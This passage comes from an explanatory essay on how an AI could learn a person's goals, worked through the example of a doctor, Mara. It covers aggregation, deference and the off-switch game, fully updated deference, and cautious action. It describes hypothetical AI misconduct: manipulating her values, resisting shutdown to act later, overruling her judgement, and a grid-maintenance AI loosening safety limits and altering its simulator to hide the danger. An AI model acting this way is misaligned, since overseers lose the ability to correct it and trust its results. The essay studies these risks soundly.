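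The rate they settle on depends on how fast each of them gives way. Suppose Adam starts at 1 and Eve at 3. If Adam closes one-eighth of the remaining gap in each round and Eve closes two-eighths, they settle on about 1.67. If they swap speeds, they settle on about 2.33. Now suppose washing up would be a loss for Adam of 40% of the distance between his best and worst outcomes, and a loss for Eve of 20% of hers. At a rate of 1.67, Eve's loss is 0.33 on Adam's scale, which is less than his 0.40, so she does the dishes. At 2.33, her loss is 0.47, so he does them. In both cases, the person who gives way faster does the dishes.

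On this approach, a good hypothesis is one that matches the rate people settle on for converting one person's utilities into another's. If Mara and a colleague were dividing up holiday shifts, an AI could predict their rate and the hospital could see whether it was right. With three or more people, we can also check whether the rates are consistent. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to multiply Eve's utilities by 2 to convert them to Adam's, and Adam and Susanne agree to multiply Adam's by 2 to convert them to Susanne's. Eve's should then be multiplied by 4 to convert them to Susanne's. If Eve and Susanne have separately agreed on 3, the three rates can't all be objective facts, and an AI that reported them as facts would be wrong.

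But the method assumes that each person's own preferences are already coherent, and the casino experiment casts doubt on that. It needs some good will, because one person might refuse to move in order to exploit the other, as Narens and Skyrms acknowledge. It also can't identify an unfair agreement. If Mara always gives way faster than her colleague, she will work most of the holidays, and the AI will still be right about the rate. The method can't check the item she rejected, because it compares how much outcomes matter to different people and doesn't show which outcomes anyone wants for their own sake.

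### Weighing past, present and future selves

A person's values at one age can also conflict with her values at another. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes his own long struggle over whether to adopt a child. He now values time with friends that he would have to give up as a parent. But he has seen other people's values change when they became parents, so he might come to love a life that he wouldn't choose today.

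His solution is to combine a person's current beliefs with a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he describes himself as a collective made up of selves with different values. Suppose Mara is deciding whether to save 10% or 15% of her income for retirement, and her selves value the options as follows:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights of 0.33 each | Total with weights of 25%, 25% and 50% |
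|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 10% | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Save 15% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.27 | 7.25 |

Saving 10% is best if her three selves get equal weight, and saving 15% is best if her future self gets half the weight. If the other two selves share the rest equally, the best choice switches from 10% to 15% when her future self's weight passes about 37%. So a small disagreement about weights can change which choice is best, even if everyone agrees on what each self wants.

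Pettigrew offers considerations for setting the weights but no formula. A past self has a stronger claim if it made sacrifices for later goals, and a future self has a stronger claim if it shares more of a person's present beliefs, hopes and values. The selves' utilities also need a common scale. If all the utilities for Mara's future self were doubled, equal weights would favour saving 15%, by 9.57 to 7.92. Mara can't negotiate a conversion rate with her seventy-year-old self, as Adam and Eve could with each other.

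A good hypothesis about Mara would then describe what she valued, what she values now and what she will value, and would state the weight of each. The hospital could check the account of her past against old letters, and could seal the AI's predictions about her future and check them in ten years. These checks would expose a badly wrong description of one of her selves, though the earlier doubts about identifying anyone's goals still apply. They wouldn't expose bad weights, because no observation shows how much say each self ought to have.

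Averaging also doesn't screen out values that someone has manipulated. In later work on nudging, Pettigrew discusses an objection that the philosopher L. A. Paul raised with Sunstein. If we judge a nudge by whether people approve of it afterwards, they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. An AI that had taught Mara to want respect could win her later approval in the same way. Her past and present selves would still count against the change, but averaging would also give weight to the self that the AI had altered.

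### Letting people correct every standard

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a system in which no standard is final. He argues in *Learning Normativity* that no kind of feedback is completely trustworthy. When people label behaviour as good or bad, some of the labels will be wrong, and so will some of the examples they give to show an AI how to reason about such cases. Nobody can state perfectly what counts as an error at any level. An AI should therefore accept corrections to its answers, to the way it interprets those corrections, and to the way it learns to interpret them.

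For example, Mara tells the AI that she doesn't want respect. The AI has a rule that denials of embarrassing goals are weak evidence, so it keeps respect on its list of her goals. Her colleagues object that the rule would let the AI ignore almost anything she said. The hospital then tests the rule on embarrassing habits that it can verify, finds that most denials were true, and has the AI trust denials more. This correction also changes how the AI treats other doctors. If later evidence shows that people are less honest about goals than about habits, the hospital would have to revise the rule again.

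Demski's first model of such a process uses question-answering systems that help choose their successors. The designers start with several groups of systems they consider safe and a way to rank the systems in each group. A method called quantilization then picks at random from the top-scoring fraction, because the highest-scoring system may be exploiting a flaw in the ranking. Next, a system from one group proposes a new group, and a system from another group proposes how to rank it. The process repeats until further rounds change nothing, though people can restart it if they find a fault.

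A hypothesis about Mara would count as good if the surviving systems give it and no feedback at any level has overturned it. This assumes that the designers' first groups are reasonably good and that corrections usually improve them. The process can catch a bad hypothesis if somebody notices the fault or a rule learned elsewhere exposes it. But the process settling down doesn't prove that the result is good, because a system whose rule was always to trust itself over its critics would approve of that rule in every round.

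Repeated selection can also make a rare fault common. Suppose one system in a thousand has learned to look good without being good, and such systems always rank at the top. If each round keeps the best tenth, they make up 1% of the group after one round, 10% after two and all of it after three. Demski's model is more complicated, but he recognises that small risks can build up over the rounds. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he reports problems with his first formal version and doubts that quantilizers are the right starting point.

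One safeguard he considers is to continue only when each new system is better than those before it. But someone still has to judge which is better. If Mara, her colleagues and every system share a mistake, no one will correct it at any level.

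## How accurate must the hypothesis be, and how should an AI act while it is unverified?

The hospital may never verify the AI's list of Mara's goals, but it still has to decide how an AI may use the list. If the AI uses it to suggest training courses, a mistake does little harm because Mara can ignore the suggestions. If a much more capable AI manages her whole working life with the list as its only objective, the same mistake could do great harm before anyone corrects it. How accurate the list must be therefore depends on how hard the AI pursues the goals on it and whether someone can stop the AI.

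### Goals the list leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about. Because resources are limited, the AI eventually can increase the items in its objective only by reducing the others. The paper proves that if the AI settles on a final state, each omitted item is at its lowest possible level.

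We can adapt the arithmetic of the paper's main example, a system that recommends online content. Suppose Mara cares equally about her patients, family, friends and health, but the AI's list of her goals omits friends and health. Each goal has a score of at least 0, her welfare is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. She has just had a long holiday with friends, so she starts with high scores for friends and health.

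| Patients and family (each) | Friends and health (each) | Total on the AI's list | Mara's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete list is useful at first. If Mara follows the AI's advice until all four scores reach 5 and then stops, she gains 4 points. An AI whose only objective is the list would continue to the last row, because its own total is still rising.

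Her welfare stops falling at 14.1 only because no score can go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted item can fall far enough, the AI will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level. They assume that the objective never changes, that the AI pursues it as far as possible, and that taking any item to an extreme makes the world either impossible or undesirable. They also assume that increasing one item always takes resources from others. But real goals can support each other. A rested doctor treats patients better, so an AI whose objective covered only patients would protect Mara's sleep, though only as far as that helped the patients.

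### How small a mistake can be

Counting a means as an end can be just as harmful. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) calculate how small this mistake can be and still cause harm in the three-state toy world, where an agent can stay at a means forever instead of reaching the end.

Suppose Mara wants equipment grants for her ward, each worth 20 to her. To get one, she must first spend a week at dinners with donors, which she counts as −1. Ordinary weeks count as 0, and a chance at a grant comes up about once every 100 of them. If she takes every chance, she gains 19 every 102 weeks, or about 0.19 a week.

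Now suppose the AI mistakes the donors' good opinion for one of her ends and counts a week of dinners as +1. By its figures, taking every grant is worth 21 ÷ 102, or about 0.21 a week, but attending dinners forever without asking for money is worth 1 a week. It fills her diary with dinners, and she loses 1 every week, the worst possible result in this example. The formula from Marklund and colleagues shows that the AI will do this if it credits the dinners with more than

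(0.01 × 20) ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.2

where 0.01 is the weekly chance of an opportunity. An error that gives the means just 1% of the end's value is therefore enough.

If a chance came up every ten weeks, the same AI would pursue the grants, because by its figures they would be worth 21 ÷ 12, or 1.75 a week. The danger arises when a valuable end is rarely within reach and an unrewarding means to it is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the AI earns credit for each short success, it might never move on to longer ones, because a cured patient would leave and the credit would stop.

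The theorem covers only the toy world, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of this confusion is probably too strict for real settings. Still, the theorem suggests that the hospital should concentrate its checks on the listed ends that an AI can easily supply. An AI could arrange compliments for Mara every day, so wrongly listing respect as an end could do more damage than wrongly listing something the AI can rarely supply.

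### Why capability matters

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes. To avoid this, the objective would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. In their simplest case,

information needed ≥ D ÷ a

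where a is the chance that a given outcome is within the AI's reach, and D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and we want the AI to reach a safe one 90% of the time. Then

D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

If a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte. An objective of that size is easily manageable, so the alarming conclusion depends on much larger numbers. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the AI might need millions or billions of such descriptions in case some outcomes turn out to be impossible.

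Their main theorem also assumes that an AI can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. An extension lets the AI generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People's goals have more structure than this. If an AI learns that Mara hates to see one patient in pain, it can infer a lot about how she feels about other patients' pain. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adequate description of her goals would be impossibly long.

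A companion result shows that even an objective with very little information about what people want can improve on doing nothing if the AI pursues it weakly enough. Developers already limit how hard language models pursue a learned reward, for example by keeping them close to their original behaviour or stopping training early. The hospital could similarly let an AI adjust Mara's rota by an hour or two but not redesign her job.

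### When asking is better than acting

Another safeguard is for the AI to keep several hypotheses about Mara's goals and consult her before it acts. Van Roy notes that Midas would have been fine if the genie had asked whether he meant food too. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model an AI that wants to serve a person but is unsure whether an action would benefit her in *The Off-Switch Game*. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. They prove that if she always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

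Suppose the AI is considering moving Mara to a more prominent job. This is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If she always decided correctly, asking would be worth 6, because she would accept the good moves and reject the bad ones. If she errs with probability e, she rejects some good moves and accepts some bad ones, and asking is worth

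0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Asking is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the AI favours acting, it should ask only if Mara is less likely than the AI to be wrong. For example, an AI that is 90% confident should overrule her if she errs more than 10% of the time.

The threshold can be much lower when the possible gain exceeds the possible loss. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an AI that is 90% sure a woman would like an expensive hotel. Booking it without asking her is worth 40 on average. Asking first would be worth 40.5 if she always answered correctly, but an error rate of about 1.2% would cancel the difference.

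These calculations are worrying for Mara because people are often wrong about their own motives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people who make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. If someone is wrong 27% of the time when 10 points are at stake, their formula implies that she is wrong less than 0.01% of the time when 100 are. Self-deception needn't follow this pattern, and choice blindness occurred even with people's most extreme moral ratings.

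The AI also has to estimate e, and nobody can measure how often Mara is wrong about her ultimate goals. In the job example, asking when the AI should have acted loses at most 1 point if she does better than a coin toss, while acting when it should have asked can lose up to 4. Poor evidence about her reliability is therefore a reason to ask.

This changes if the wrong job is much worse for Mara. If she would lose 100 points instead of 10, acting is worth −34 and asking is worth 6 − 46e. The AI should leave her where she is if e is above about 13%, because the risk of a mistaken "yes" is too high even if it asks. It could also ask a question she can answer more reliably. She may know that she would hate the meetings in the new job, even if she can't say whether she wants respect for its own sake.

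An AI may also ask for information without deferring to the answer. Neth shows that if Alice errs 2% of the time, the AI would book the hotel whatever she said, even if it were willing to listen to her. Whether it defers therefore depends on its initial beliefs about her preferences, and its designers may find those beliefs as hard to get right as a reward function.

### The objection from fully updated deference

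In the job example, an uncertain AI defers because Mara knows something it doesn't. But it may learn the same thing by watching her, which would give it less reason to let her decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a year of observation raises the AI's confidence in the new job from 60% to 99%. Acting is then worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the AI will stop deferring if it thinks Mara's error rate, e, is above 1%.

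This is fine if the AI has interpreted the evidence correctly. If it has a bad rule for inferring goals, more evidence may only make it more confident in the wrong goals. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People trying to switch it off argue that it still doesn't know the colour. It asks, learns that the answer is red, and goes ahead. An AI that expects to learn the answer may also resist being switched off before then, so that it can act on the answer later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

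Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied that the AI would still let people switch it off for the reasons the paper gives, because it would start with weak beliefs about their goals and refine them gradually. He also argued that a procedure for learning human goals is progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is more useful than an instruction to guess them. Yudkowsky agreed that such a procedure could be simpler than a full description of human goals. But he said that if the procedure is wrong, the AI will pursue whatever it has learned and still have no reason to accept correction.

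Other defenders say the problem lies in the AI's initial beliefs. If those beliefs give the true goals some probability, and the AI interprets the evidence properly, it should stop deferring only when it knows better than the people it serves. This is a good answer to the claim that learning itself makes an AI dangerous, but it doesn't help the hospital much, because nobody has been able to verify whether the AI interprets Mara's behaviour properly.

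Some uncertainty might also never go away, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. But uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask Mara only if her answer would tell it something new. Suppose the AI has seen all the evidence, is still 60% confident in the new-job hypothesis, and can already predict that she will say no. Asking is then worth 0, because she would reject the move, while acting is worth 2.

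Assistants that still have much to learn may be far from the point where they would stop deferring to people, and keeping them uncertain about what people want could be useful until then. With a more capable AI, the hospital would need people to be able to stop it regardless of how good it thinks their judgement is. A rule that it must always obey a stop order would sometimes block a good plan, but that is reasonable while its goals are unverified. However, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI would follow such a rule.

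### Doing less until the evidence improves

Narrow value learning avoids the question of Mara's ultimate goals by confining the AI to a task such as booking appointments, where mistakes are soon noticed. But a narrow task can still have far-reaching consequences. Marklund and colleagues describe an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If its objective rewards fewer power cuts and more passed simulation tests, it could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator to hide the danger. The hospital should therefore restrict what the AI can change as well as the goals it pursues.

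An AI with a broader role can look for plans that do reasonably well under every plausible hypothesis. Suppose it is 70% confident that Mara stays late because she wants respect, and 30% confident that she wants to be at home but misjudges her paperwork. Each plan would be worth the following to her:

| Plan | If she wants respect | If she wants to be at home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her more visible work | +10 | −12 | 3.4 |
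| Make her leave by five | −6 | +10 | −1.2 |
| Cut her paperwork | +3 | +4 | 3.3 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More visible work has the highest average score, but cutting her paperwork averages only 0.1 less and helps her either way, so a cautious AI would cut the paperwork. It can do this without knowing which hypothesis is right, as long as the table includes the right one or something close to it. The scores under different hypotheses also need a common scale, as they did for Mara's past and future selves.

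Too much caution would prevent the AI from acting. If it had to consider every possible set of human goals, however implausible, every plan would be bad under some hypothesis. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that when an AI might sacrifice any amount of an omitted goal for a tiny gain elsewhere, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Someone therefore has to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched to consider.

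One cautious rule is to avoid changing anything the list omits. Any gain on the list would then be a real gain for Mara, but the AI would have to know what the list omits. The rule can also block worthwhile changes. In the example with four goals, it would keep her friends and health at 7 each, leaving no resources to improve anything else, so her welfare would stay at 16 instead of reaching 20.

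If its steps are reversible, an AI can make such trade-offs while people watch the results. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the person regularly gives the AI a new objective covering whatever most needs improving at the time. They prove that each step helps if it is small enough and the AI doesn't waste resources. Mara would start by naming her patients and family, then stop the AI when all four scores reached 5. She wouldn't need a complete list of her goals, but she would have to notice that she was losing touch with friends or sleeping badly.

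A trial of the new job shows when this is better than asking in advance. Suppose a month's trial has a tenth of the full effect, so it is worth +1 if the job suits her and −1 if it doesn't. If she then always judges correctly whether to stay, the trial is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6

If she misjudges the trial with probability q, the trial is worth 5.6 − 9q. Suppose she would be wrong 30% of the time if she decided before trying the job, but only 10% of the time afterwards. Asking is then worth 3 and the trial 4.7. If experience didn't improve her judgement, the trial would be worth 2.9, less than asking.

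The trial's effects also have to be reversible. Mara can return to her old job after a month, but she can't get back a birthday she missed, and a longer trial might change what she wants. Neth gives the more extreme example of an AI that stops climate change by permanently turning the sky orange. A change like that would require much stronger evidence about people's goals than cutting Mara's paperwork does.
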